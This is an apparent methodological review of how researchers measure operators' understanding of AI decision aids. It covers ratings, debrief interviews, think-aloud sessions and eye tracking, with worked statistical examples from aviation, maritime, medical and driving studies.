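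In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) used an altered version of a Hoffman scale in an online survey completed by 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at still images of ships on a collision course and wrote what they would do. They then saw the same images with output from an "assistant", which gave a decision and showed how much rudder and speed had each influenced it. The researchers drew this output themselves, without working software, and made it correct every time.

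Participants then rated eight statements from 1 to 5, which cover very different things.

| Statement, shortened | What the answer reflects |
|---|---|
| I had difficulty understanding the output | Whether the picture was readable |
| The assistant distracts me | Annoyance |
| The explanations help me understand the decision | Belief about one's own understanding |
| The decision was useful | Usefulness |
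| The outputs are very predictable | Whether the assistant did what one expected |
| I would follow it in daily situations | Intention to comply |
| I would override it if my view differed | Willingness to disagree |
| I changed what I intended to do | Influence on the decision |

Participants found the output easy to understand, rating the statement about difficulty only 1.7 on average. They mostly denied changing their plans because of it, with a median rating of 2. These results are consistent because the participants' own decisions had generally been right before the assistant appeared, so they had nothing to change. People who understood the assistant thoroughly and people who barely looked at it could have given the same answers.

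Adding the eight ratings together causes further problems. The answers were not very consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha was 0.63 for the simple traffic scenario and 0.61 for the complex one, and a statistical analysis found three separate factors. Answers about predictability and overriding tended to run opposite to the rest, so the researchers reverse-scored them. As a result, participants who found the assistant predictable got a lower total, and those who would never override it got a higher one. Being able to predict a system is close to the best evidence of understanding it, so this total is no use as a measure of understanding.

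Participants' free-text comments were more revealing. Some pointed out that faulty sensors or false position signals would produce wrong advice, and others doubted that the assistant could handle several encounters in a row. These comments described when the system would fail, which none of the eight statements covered. Ratings are still useful for finding displays that people dislike or can't read, as ARTIMATION's storyboard shows, but testing understanding requires questions with checkable answers.

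### How to run a debrief

ARTIMATION's interviews produced some checkable answers of this kind. Experienced controllers said that they often intervene with several aircraft so that the burden doesn't fall on a single flight, whereas the algorithm tended to change the routes of fewer. This matched the software, which used the number of direction changes as one of its three criteria. The same controllers had given their understanding only middling ratings, and some said they were unsure which parameters the algorithm used. The interviews identified something the controllers understood and something they didn't, which a rating of 3 or 4 out of 5 could not do.

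A useful debrief starts with a replay, so that the answers don't depend on memory alone. MAHALO's simulator, which MAHALO's *Project Deliverables* describes, records the radar picture and every action and can play a session back. Suppose that a controller has accepted a left turn for one of two converging aircraft. The interviewer could proceed like this:

1. Replay the run and stop just before the advice appears. Ask the controller what is going on and what they would do.
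2. Show the advice as it appeared at the time, and ask what they made of it.
3. Change something, for instance by slowing the other aircraft, and ask what the system would advise now.
4. Ask why the system proposed the original turn.
5. Show the system's explanation, if it has one, and ask whether anything in it is new.

The prediction in step 3 comes before any explanation because the explanation may give the answer away. The experimenter can score the prediction like a level 3 probe. Step 4 is less reliable on its own because the controller may give their own reason rather than the AI's.

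The interviewer's prompts also need to be neutral, such as "What were you looking at here?" Asking "Did you notice that it was aiming for ten miles?" reveals what the controller should have noticed. "Why didn't you check the third aircraft?" is worse because it also sounds like an accusation. Controllers may be especially keen to seem well informed if their employer will see the recording.

Even with good prompts, people tend to produce reasons after the fact. A controller who accepted the turn at a glance may sincerely say later that he had considered the wind and the traffic behind. Stopping the replay before the outcome helps, because knowing the result can distort these accounts as it distorts self-ratings. Researchers can also check the accounts against the log. If the controller pressed accept two seconds after the advice appeared, he is unlikely to have worked through all the reasons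 he now gives. He may well understand the advice now, but researchers cannot tell from the interview whether he did when he accepted it.

### Coding the answers

Two people should then sort the answers independently, without knowing which display each controller had used. Suppose they sort 60 explanations by whether each one gives the system's reason or only the controller's own. They both choose "system's reason" for 10 and "own reason" for 38, and they disagree on 12, with six disagreements in each direction. They agree 80 percent of the time, but they would often agree by chance because both put most answers in the "own reason" category.

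Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the earlier formula corrects test scores for guessing:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the observed proportion of agreement and c the proportion expected by chance. Each rater chose "system's reason" for 16 of the 60 answers and "own reason" for 44, so c = (16/60)² + (44/60)² = 0.61. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.49, which most researchers would consider only moderate. The raters should discuss their disagreements, write clearer definitions and try them on new answers before anyone compares the displays. The definition of "system's reason" should come from the software's log or its designers, or two raters may agree perfectly on a plausible mistake.

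### Thinking aloud: the 12-knot catch-up

In a think-aloud session, operators talk while they work, which leaves them less time to invent reasons. But talking competes with the task, especially for controllers, who normally spend much of their time on the radio. Experts also do many things without putting them into words, so they may have noticed something they did not mention. If operators go quiet, the experimenter should say only "keep talking", since asking for reasons would make them analyse what they would otherwise just do.

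In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched software control a simulated sector, so that they did not have to talk while directing traffic themselves. The study used two agents from Project Bluebird, a British partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon optimises plans for all the aircraft together. The display circled the aircraft that the agent was taking into account when directing another, listed the agent's recent instructions and, for Falcon, drew its plans.

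Hawk marked one aircraft, TomJet, as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers noticed that the other aircraft was only 12 knots faster, "which is basically nothing", and said that TomJet had never mattered. At that speed difference, an aircraft starting ten nautical miles behind would take 25 minutes to reach the five-mile limit. The controllers had identified why Hawk marked TomJet and why the speed difference didn't justify it, but a rating scale would have recorded only a drop of a point or two in their trust.

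The controllers also said they did not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft that they would have returned to its own navigation. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but "a lot to interpret". Their opinion of an agent fell further each time it repeated a mistake. Procter and colleagues call the findings preliminary and do not say how many controllers took part or how often each kind of comment occurred. The study therefore shows what thinking aloud can reveal, but not how many controllers understood the agents.

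The display also made it easy to think that Hawk plans ahead. Hawk does not plan beyond its next instruction, but Procter and colleagues note that controllers can look at its past instructions and judge whether they are consistent with a plan. A controller might describe that plan convincingly, and a rater might mistake the description for good understanding. Asking controllers what Hawk plans to do after its next instruction would expose the mistake, because the correct answer is that it has no plan beyond that instruction.

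Procter and colleagues do not report testing the controllers' diagnosis of the catch-up against Hawk's behavior. An experimenter could ask the controllers at which closing speeds of the faster aircraft (12, 40 or 80 knots) Hawk would circle TomJet, then replay the scene at each speed to check their predictions.

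## Eye tracking: intensive-care doctors and AI treatment advice

Ratings, debriefs and thinking aloud depend on what people are able and willing to report, whereas an eye tracker records where they look while they work. In one experiment, intensive-care doctors wore eye trackers while an AI advised them on drug doses. How much they looked at the AI's explanations had no clear relation to how useful they later said the explanations were.

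### How gaze becomes data

The doctors' glasses had three cameras, one facing forwards and one pointing at each eye. Software located the pupils and calculated which point in the forward view the doctor was looking at. The wearer first has to look at markers in known positions to calibrate the software. Other trackers, such as the Tobii Pro Nano, sit in front of a screen. The Nano takes 60 readings a second and is accurate to about 0.3 degrees, or 5 millimetres on a screen a metre away.

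The eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jump to the next (a saccade). The experimenter marks regions of the scene, such as the radar or the panel that shows the AI's proposal, and assigns each fixation to a region. Most of the measures are counts of these fixations or sums of their durations.

| Measure | Calculation | Possible meanings of a high value |
|---|---|---|
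| Number of fixations | Fixations within the region | Interest, or a lot to read |
| Dwell time | Total time the eyes rest on the region, often as a share of all looking | Importance, or difficulty |
| Number of glances | Separate visits to the region | Regular monitoring, or forgetting what was there |
| Average fixation length | Dwell time divided by number of fixations | Careful reading, or confusion |
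| Pupil size | Average diameter | Mental effort, or dim light |
| Blink rate | Blinks per minute | Usually, less concentration |

The order in which people look at things can matter more than these totals. Suppose two ship's officers each look at a proposed turn for eight seconds and at the radar for six. One checks the radar and then accepts the turn, while the other accepts first and checks afterwards. Their dwell times are identical, but only the first officer could have used the radar to decide. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* makes a similar point about doctors reading chest X-rays with AI help. Whether a doctor finally adopts the AI's advice does not show whether they went back to the image to check it.

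Gaze mostly provides evidence about perception, level 1 of situation awareness. An officer who never looked at the radar can't have seen the fishing boat there, although the lookout may have told him about it. If he did look, that is weaker evidence that he saw the boat, and weaker still that he understood what it meant for the turn. Gaze provides only ambiguous evidence about levels 2 and 3. Repeated glances between the ferry and the proposed track may mean he is comparing them or that he is confused. Glances at the water the ship is about to enter may mean he is anticipating the next few minutes. The reviews that Moens and colleagues collected treat eye tracking as a measure of level 1, whereas researchers have used EEG for all three levels.

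### The doctors and the AI

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the gaze of 19 doctors with between two months and 14 years of experience in intensive care. Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient was a mannequin, and an experimenter played the nurse. Each case went as follows:

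1. The doctor examined the patient and read the data.
2. The nurse asked for doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour.
3. A 60-inch screen by the bed showed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations.
4. The doctor confirmed or changed the prescription.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a working AI. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Other doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93 percent of the safe and unsafe labels. The first case was always safe, so that an early bad recommendation would not put the doctor off the AI.

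The explanations imitated those of real systems that learn treatment policies from past patients. One described in words how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives. Another gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying soon. A third ranked the five most important pieces of patient data, and the last listed the three past cases that had most influenced the AI. All four appeared together, one in each corner of the screen, and the researchers changed their positions between cases.

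The marked regions were the mannequin, the vital-signs monitor, the paper chart and the AI screen, with a smaller region for each explanation.

| Average number of fixations per case (95% confidence interval) | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 (593–814) | 962 (861–1,063) |
| Each explanation | 75 (59–90) | 94 (77–111) |

Doctors made about 37 percent more fixations on the screen when the advice was unsafe (p = 0.002). They evidently reacted to something odd about the doses, but the count doesn't show whether they were checking the doses, puzzling over them or looking for an excuse to ignore them.

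The doctors' prescriptions suggest that they resisted unsafe advice to some extent. Their final noradrenaline dose differed from the AI's by an average of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute when the advice was safe and 0.30 when it was unsafe. For fluid, the difference was about the same (171 millilitres an hour with safe advice and 155 with unsafe). But doctors typically differed from the group's average by 217 millilitres an hour even before seeing any advice, so the fluid figures are weak evidence of whether they resisted unsafe advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a companion paper, reports that doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop every unsafe one.

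### Did the doctors use the explanations?

Nagendran and colleagues found no significant increase in how much doctors looked at the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe, and concluded that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" the doctors. Explanations are supposed to help people reject bad advice, for example by letting a doctor see that the reasons given don't justify a strange dose. Doctors who use explanations this way should look at them more when the advice is unsafe.

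Each explanation still drew 19 more fixations when the advice was unsafe, a rise of about 25 percent. If the two averages are independent, the confidence intervals in the table imply that the true difference lies between about 4 fewer fixations and 42 more. The screen as a whole drew 37 percent more fixations, and the same rise for an explanation would be 28 fixations, well within that range. If the table's figures are averages per explanation, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or about 30 percent, whereas Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself.

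The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a difference of this kind. The study also lost some doctors because the glasses could not reliably find their pupils, a common problem with eye tracking. The result therefore rules out a very large shift of attention to the explanations, but not a moderate one.

Two features of the design also limit how far the result generalizes. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a doctor who checked them because the dose looked wrong would have learned nothing about the error. Explanations that revealed the error might have held attention longer. The unsafe doses were also so extreme that an experienced doctor could reject them from medical knowledge alone. Explanations may matter more when a dose is only slightly wrong.

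After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the four explanations from 0 to 4. The ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of them. With 19 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest one.

The explanation based on past cases shows the mismatch between gaze and usefulness more clearly. The doctors rated it lowest, at 1.4, against 3.2 for the explanations overall. Yet it drew the most gaze for its size, about 6.1 times what random looking would produce, compared with 3.3 times for the ranked patient data. This is probably because the past cases took more reading, while the ranking was mostly a graphic. A designer who judged explanations by dwell time would have picked the one doctors found least useful.

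The doctors blinked about 20 times a minute while looking at the AI screen and six times a minute while looking at the paper chart. Because people usually blink less when they concentrate, the doctors may have been concentrating less on the AI than their many fixations suggest.

Nagendran and colleagues did not test what the doctors had understood. They could have blanked the screen after the final prescription and asked, for instance, which piece of patient data had counted most in the AI's recommendation. The ranking on the screen had shown the correct answer, so the doctors' responses would have shown whether those who looked at it longest had learned anything from it.

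### Does gaze agree with probes?

*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 25 studies that compared bodily signals with direct measures of awareness in the same people. Eye tracking was the most common technique, and measures of where and how long people looked correlated with awareness scores. Results for heart measures were mixed, and the few EEG results were positive.

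These correlations should be interpreted with care because the direct measures included SART self-ratings as well as probes. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* (Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues, 2021) summarizes several earlier results in which the relation was weak.

| Task | Gaze measure | Awareness measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated air traffic control | Share of time on a particular aircraft | SAGAT | Gaze explained 7% of the variation at level 1 and 9% overall |
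| Simulated resuscitation of a newborn | Share of attention on the patient monitor | SAGAT | Correlation of 0.39, not significant (p = 0.07) |
| Watching gauges in a laboratory | Share of glances at a relevant region | Freeze probes | Correlation of 0.10 |
| Construction work with tripping hazards | Dwell time and number of fixations | SART | Negative correlation |

Such studies often use a single region, which is a weakness because a good operator divides attention among many. Grundgeiger and colleagues used a model of ideal scanning. Experts estimated how often the information in each region changes and how much it matters to the task, and the model used these estimates to calculate the share of dwell time each region should get. Participants fit the model well if their actual shares correlated closely with the ideal ones.

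The model was tested on 61 anaesthetists, who put a simulated patient to sleep and inserted a breathing tube. During the insertion, the patient's heart rate fell from 74 to 51 beats a minute. Immediately afterwards, the anaesthetists answered questions about the patient and about events in the room, such as a light going off.

Only 13 of the 61 anaesthetists had noticed the fall in heart rate. During the insertion, the group spent more than 90 percent of their dwell time on the patient and less than 1 percent on the monitoring equipment, which helps to explain why so few noticed. They could still have heard the change in the monitor's sound, but an eye tracker can't detect what people hear.

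How closely participants' scanning matched the ideal during the insertion correlated with their level 1 scores at 0.255 (p = 0.047), explaining only about 7 percent of the variation. The share of time spent looking at the monitoring equipment had nearly the same correlation, at 0.257. For levels 2 and 3, an expert read all the answers and judged whether each participant had grasped the patient's condition. Only 16 had, and their scanning was not significantly closer to the ideal than that of the others. The test of comprehension was crude, with one question for each of the higher levels and a single yes-or-no verdict, but the results fit the view that gaze mainly reflects level 1.

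### Predicting awareness from the body

A more ambitious approach trains a statistical model to predict probe scores from many signals, so that experimenters could eventually do without the freezes. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025), 31 people flew a simplified aircraft simulator while watching instruments, an autopilot, radios and fuel tanks. The simulator froze 12 times in 24 minutes, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91, six for each level of situation awareness. Some questions concerned the automation, such as whether the autopilot was about to fail.

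Six sensors recorded eye movements, EEG, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance. To test a model, Smith and colleagues withheld a fifth of the trials, built the model on the rest and predicted the withheld scores. They then repeated this until every trial had had its turn. The measure of success is

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared differences from the average score).

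A perfect model scores 1, one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

| Sensors | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, in one model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| All six, one model each, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Eye tracker and EEG, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
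| EEG alone | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Eye tracker alone | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

As a further check, the researchers shuffled the awareness scores across trials 50 times and rebuilt the models each time. None of the shuffled versions did as well as the real ones, so the signals do contain some information about awareness, though not much. A Q² of 0.36 means that the typical error is only about 20 percent smaller than if the model had predicted the average every time. Smith and colleagues accept that this may not be accurate enough for practical use.

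Even these figures may overstate how well a model would work on a new operator. Every participant appeared in both the training data and the withheld data, so a model could learn what a particular person's signals look like when that person scores well. The scores were also running averages of three consecutive trials, so a withheld score shared two of its three trials with the score next to it, which was often in the training data. Shuffling does not control for this overlap, because it separates neighbouring scores. Withholding all the data from some participants would be a fairer test.

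Surprisingly, the eye measures predicted level 3 better than level 1. They included pupil size, blinking and how repetitive the eye movements were, but not which instrument the person was looking at. They probably reflect a general state, such as alertness or strain, that affects answers at every level, so the result doesn't mean that gaze reveals what people expect to happen. A model based on these measures can estimate that an operator's awareness is low, but it cannot identify what the operator has missed.

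Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) use SART as part of the target for the neural network in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework*. The network predicted the self-ratings of people in a simulated nuclear emergency from expert-defined factors such as training, stress and interface quality. They tested it by leaving out one case at a time, and its error on the overall rating was 13.8 percent. They do not report the error of a model that always predicts the average rating, so it is hard to say how good that is. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (2026) also relies on self-ratings for its main eye-tracking result, a difference in peak saccade speed between people who rated their awareness higher and lower.

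Chen and colleagues also built a model that estimated awareness over time from skin conductance and pupil size. Its estimates differed from SAGAT scores by about 2 percent, which the researchers take as strong agreement. But the SAGAT scores ranged only from 0.778 to 0.791 over four phases of the emergency, and a constant estimate of 0.78 would have been closer to each of them than the model was. The source of the four scores is also unclear, because the methods section describes only two pauses for SAGAT questions.

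### Using gaze to guide drone supervisors

An eye tracker can also trigger help while the operator is working. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student supervised simulated drone operators to protect a convoy, using three large screens and a tabletop display. If the student did not look at the relevant part of the map screen within three seconds of an important event, such as the loss of a drone, a message or a flashing red box appeared.

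Each student completed one mission with these cues and one without. Scores out of 100 combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. Students scored higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but the improvement was clear only among those who started with the mission without cues. Those who started with the cues scored about the same on both missions (p = 0.77).

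One would expect this pattern if practice helped about as much as the cues. Suppose the cues add c points and practice adds p. Students who had the cues second would score c + p higher with cues than without. Students who had them first would score c − p higher, which is close to zero when c and p are similar. The average of the two differences is c, so the cues may still have helped. This assumes that practice adds the same amount in either order, which may be wrong if the cues taught students where to look in the later mission. Jei and colleagues recommend a new experiment with separate groups.

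Another reason for doubt is that 88 percent of the students said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues worked unconsciously, but the effect could also be due to chance or practice. The students did not decide significantly faster with the cues after an interruption.

With the cues, the students' median dwell time on the bar showing the convoy's health fell from 19 to 13 seconds. Jei and colleagues think that the students looked at the bar more without the cues because the convoy was in more trouble, so the drop may not mean that the cues made them less aware of the convoy. It may also be due to chance, since it was one of only two significant differences among 16 comparisons.

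The follow-up, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026), compared visual cues alone with visual cues plus sound in 35 participants. C5ISR is a military abbreviation for command, communications and surveillance systems. Adding sound raised the mission score by about 9 points (p = 0.049). With sound, participants also noticed 64.3 percent of major events before any cue appeared, compared with 45.8 percent with visual cues alone, perhaps because the sounds kept them alert. The system triggered cues both when people missed an event and when they failed to act on one. Because it triggered cues just as often in both conditions, Jei and colleagues conclude that sound helped people notice events but not make faster decisions about them.

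Jei and colleagues also divided the map screen into 21 regions and measured how often each participant's gaze repeated the same sequence. Participants with a moderate amount of repetition scored best. Those who stayed in the same routine for long stretches did worse, and those with a more varied set of routines did better. These relations came from a procedure that searched many possible predictors for the best combination, and the result was not tested on new data. Some of the relations also disappeared by the second mission. They are therefore better treated as ideas to test than as advice on how to scan.

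Neither experiment shows whether gaze-driven cues improve awareness. In the first, the only evidence about awareness came from remarks in interviews. In the second, participants filled in SART after each mission, but the paper does not report the scores. The system treats looking at the right region as a sign that no help is needed, but a supervisor can look at the message about a lost drone without realizing that the road ahead is now unguarded.

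Freeze probes are practical in this kind of work. *FleetScape* (2026) describes a mixed-reality display for supervising fleets of 5, 10 or 15 drones, which researchers tested with SAGAT and SART and without gaze-based cues. Between 5 and 10 drones, scores for perceiving the drones' status fell from 0.88 to 0.59, while the number of points each drone inspected fell by less than 4 percent, so measuring performance alone would have missed most of the loss. Scores for projecting what the drones would do next declined more steadily, from 0.83 with 5 drones to 0.75 with 10 and 0.61 with 15.

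The same method would suit the convoy missions. The experimenter could freeze the simulation shortly after a drone is lost, with and without cues, and ask the operator which drone is gone and which part of the route is now unwatched.

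## Looking little and understanding little: two separate failures

Suppose the ship officer's screen now shows a reason beside the proposal: "Turn 20° to starboard to pass behind the ferry. Data: AIS only." An eye tracker records that he looked at this line for three seconds. That is about long enough to read it, but he may just have rested his eyes there while thinking about the ferry. Fifteen seconds would be no easier to interpret, because he might be checking the line against the radar or wondering what it means.

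Scanning effort is how much a person visually searches a display. It can vary independently of comprehension, as these four officers show. As before, the fishing boat has no AIS transmitter.

| | Good comprehension | Poor comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Low scanning effort | Reads the line once, realises that the system can't know about the fishing boat, and rejects the turn. | Sees a turn that matches his own plan and accepts it without reading the line. |
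| High scanning effort | Reads the line, checks every vessel on the radar against the AIS list, finds the fishing boat missing, and rejects the turn. | Reads the line three times, decides that AIS covers every vessel nearby, and accepts the turn. |

Both officers in the right-hand column turn towards the fishing boat, but they need different help. A flashing reminder to read the reason might help the one who skipped it. The other has already read it three times, so a reminder probably wouldn't help. Low scanning effort is also not a fault in itself. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, mention studies suggesting that skilled pilots take in an instrument with shorter looks than less skilled ones.

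### How opposite patterns cancel out

An experimenter might try to tell the two failures apart by correlating looking time with correct answers. In this invented example, 40 officers each see one such line and then answer a question about it. Half are new to the system and half have used it for a year.

| | Correct after a short look | Correct after a long look | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the system | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +0.6 |
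| Experienced with it | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | −0.6 |
| All 40 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 |

Newcomers have to read the line to learn anything, so those who look longer do better. Experienced officers recognise it at a glance, and those who look longer are puzzled. Both patterns are strong, but they cancel out in the pooled correlation, which is zero. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that looking is unrelated to understanding. The pooled correlation also depends on who takes part, and would be +0.3 with 30 newcomers and 10 experienced officers.

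To avoid this, the experimenter should divide people by something recorded beforehand, such as their experience. Dividing them after seeing their answers is risky because it is easy to split even random data into groups with opposite patterns.

*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) describes two studies of how long pilots looked at the attitude indicator, which shows how far the aircraft is pitched or banked. In one, 20 Airbus pilots flew an approach by hand, and the four who flew it best spent more time looking at this instrument than the other 16. In the other, ten Boeing 737 pilots used the autopilot on an approach that they should have abandoned. Those who spent more time looking at the attitude indicator tended to perform worse, and the five who wrongly carried on to land also looked less at the navigation display.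 Perhaps a pilot flying by hand needs the attitude indicator constantly, while one on autopilot who watches it is neglecting something else. The groups were very small, but the results suggest that looking longer at any one instrument is not necessarily better.

### Explanations that people barely read

For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to study how explanations affect trust, but changed their plan when they noticed how little time people spent on the explanations.

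Their participants worked online for pay. Each looked at data on 15 Portuguese university students, such as grades, family background and debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They made an initial prediction, saw an AI's suggestion, then made a final prediction. The analysis covers 283 people in four groups. One group saw only the suggestion, and the other three also saw which data had influenced it, shown as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or written text.

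Without an eye tracker, the researchers logged the time from the appearance of the suggestion to the final choice, which includes thinking and clicking as well as reading. The median was 5.9 seconds, and in 44.8 percent of cases people took less than five seconds. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their own choice as when it disagreed. Highlighting multiplied the time by 1.9 compared with no explanation, the bar chart by 3.2 and the text by 4.

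For some participants, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to pick the wrong answer. Of those who were shown it, 87 percent didn't comply. This probably overstates how many people skipped the explanation. The instruction came with the easiest of the 15 students, for whom the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and some participants could have read it but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

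Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because easy cases take less time. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5 percent before people saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3 percent after. But the AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, so a person who copied every suggestion would have scored 73 percent. The improvement is therefore not evidence that anyone used the explanations.

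When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people changed their minds 43 percent of the time. Longer explanations were more persuasive. Spillner and colleagues estimate that the text made people "6.5x as likely" to switch as no explanation, but 6.5 is an odds ratio, which would raise a 36 percent chance of switching to 79 percent. That estimate is for people with no previous experience of AI, and it is imprecise (confidence interval 2 to 22). For people with experience, the odds ratio was only about 1.8.

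The extra persuasion did not improve judgement. Among people without AI experience who got the text, 77 percent switched when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. They could hardly tell good advice from bad, even though people spent the most time on this explanation. These figures are descriptive and come from a small part of the sample. Spillner and colleagues asked no questions about what the explanations said, so it isn't clear whether people misread the text or understood it and found it convincing.

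### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, asked 106 Volvo employees to supervise a car that steered itself and followed another car around a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead. The obstacle had been briefly visible on a bend, about 14 seconds before the participant's car reached it.

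The first 30 drivers had only brief instructions, and their car braked by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake, but it reminded them to watch the road when they looked away. Sixteen of them had read a short manual about their duty to supervise. The remaining 60 had also had a half-hour lesson, usually days before the drive, which explained that the system does not detect objects on the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28 percent) hit the obstacle. Half of the 60 had to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to.

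Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or realised too late that they needed to act. One who hit the bag recalled, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." In the terms used for the ship, such a driver perceived the traffic correctly but mispredicted what the system would do. Scoring drivers' answers to a question such as "What will this car do if there is a bag in its lane?" just before the drive would have shown whether the trained drivers had forgotten the lesson or remembered it and still expected the car to cope.

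Looking and understanding were partly linked, however. Among the 60 drivers who had the lesson, six of the 16 who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who didn't crash. Trust in the car may have caused both the glances and the late reactions. The five drivers who crashed after reading only the manual show the two failures apart more clearly, because they kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. The crash rate might be lower on a real road, since some drivers said they knew it was a test and that hitting the object was probably not dangerous.

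A driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, supports the main finding. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers took their first evasive action later in this mode than when driving by hand, but the time until they first looked at a hazard differed in only one comparison, which the paper treats as a possible false positive.

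### Pilots who looked at the mode and did nothing

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found both neglect and misunderstanding in airline pilots. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes their experiment's setup. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines each wore an eye tracker during a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The experimenters introduced events during the flight, such as a runway change or a false label on the main flight display. Afterward, they tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation.

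The autopilot works in different modes, and the display names the current one in a few letters. In the mode called VNAV PTH, the aircraft starts its descent by itself at the planned point. In VNAV ALT it stays level. During the cruise, the experimenters put the aircraft into VNAV ALT, so a pilot who did not change the mode would fly past the point where the descent should have begun. Mumaw and Billman give the results:

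| What the pilot did | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Made sure that the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent | 4 |
| Looked at the wrong mode on the display but did not change it | 9 |
| Neither looked at it nor changed it | 7 |

Judged by the outcome alone, 16 pilots failed to monitor the autopilot, but nine of them had looked at the mode. A reminder to check it could have helped the other seven. Many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

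Some of the nine may have looked at the letters without noticing which version of VNAV they showed, while others may have read them correctly without knowing what the mode does. The knowledge test was meant to help distinguish these two mistakes. Sarter and colleagues concluded that poor displays and gaps in pilots' understanding of complicated modes both contributed.

Mumaw and Billman add that a pilot can look at an instrument while thinking about a radio call or next week's holiday. Pilots can also see what they expect to see. Before a Spanair flight crashed in 2008, the crew visually checked the wing flaps but did not notice that the setting was wrong.

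Boeing's research also found both problems. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reports that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though a green box briefly appears around the new mode. Some pilots also wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the flight plan. A brighter box might reduce the missed changes, but it would not correct the wrong assumption.

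### When the explanation replaces the search

An explanation can also draw people's eyes away from what they are supposed to check. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) studied this with photographs of chocolate moulds. Each mould held 81 bars, and participants had up to five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each photograph, they saw a simulated AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". In half the experiment, a red box also marked where the AI had supposedly found the fault.

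Müller and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 30 people each time. The second run used only the kind of fault that was hardest to see. A correctly placed box cut errors from 32.7 to 1.9 percent. However, in one trial in ten, the AI correctly called the mould faulty but the box marked an intact bar.

| Trials with a misplaced box, later version | Verdict only | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
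| Wrong answers | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Trials in which people looked at the real fault | 74.9% | 53.6% |
| Time spent searching the rest of the mould | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Time to answer | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |

The 25-point rise in errors is close to the 21-point fall in looks at the real fault, so most of the extra errors seem to come from people not finding the fault rather than seeing it and misjudging it. The time to answer hardly changed, so measuring only response time would have missed the effect. Tracking only whether people looked at the explanation would have missed it too, because people were looking at the box instead of the chocolate.

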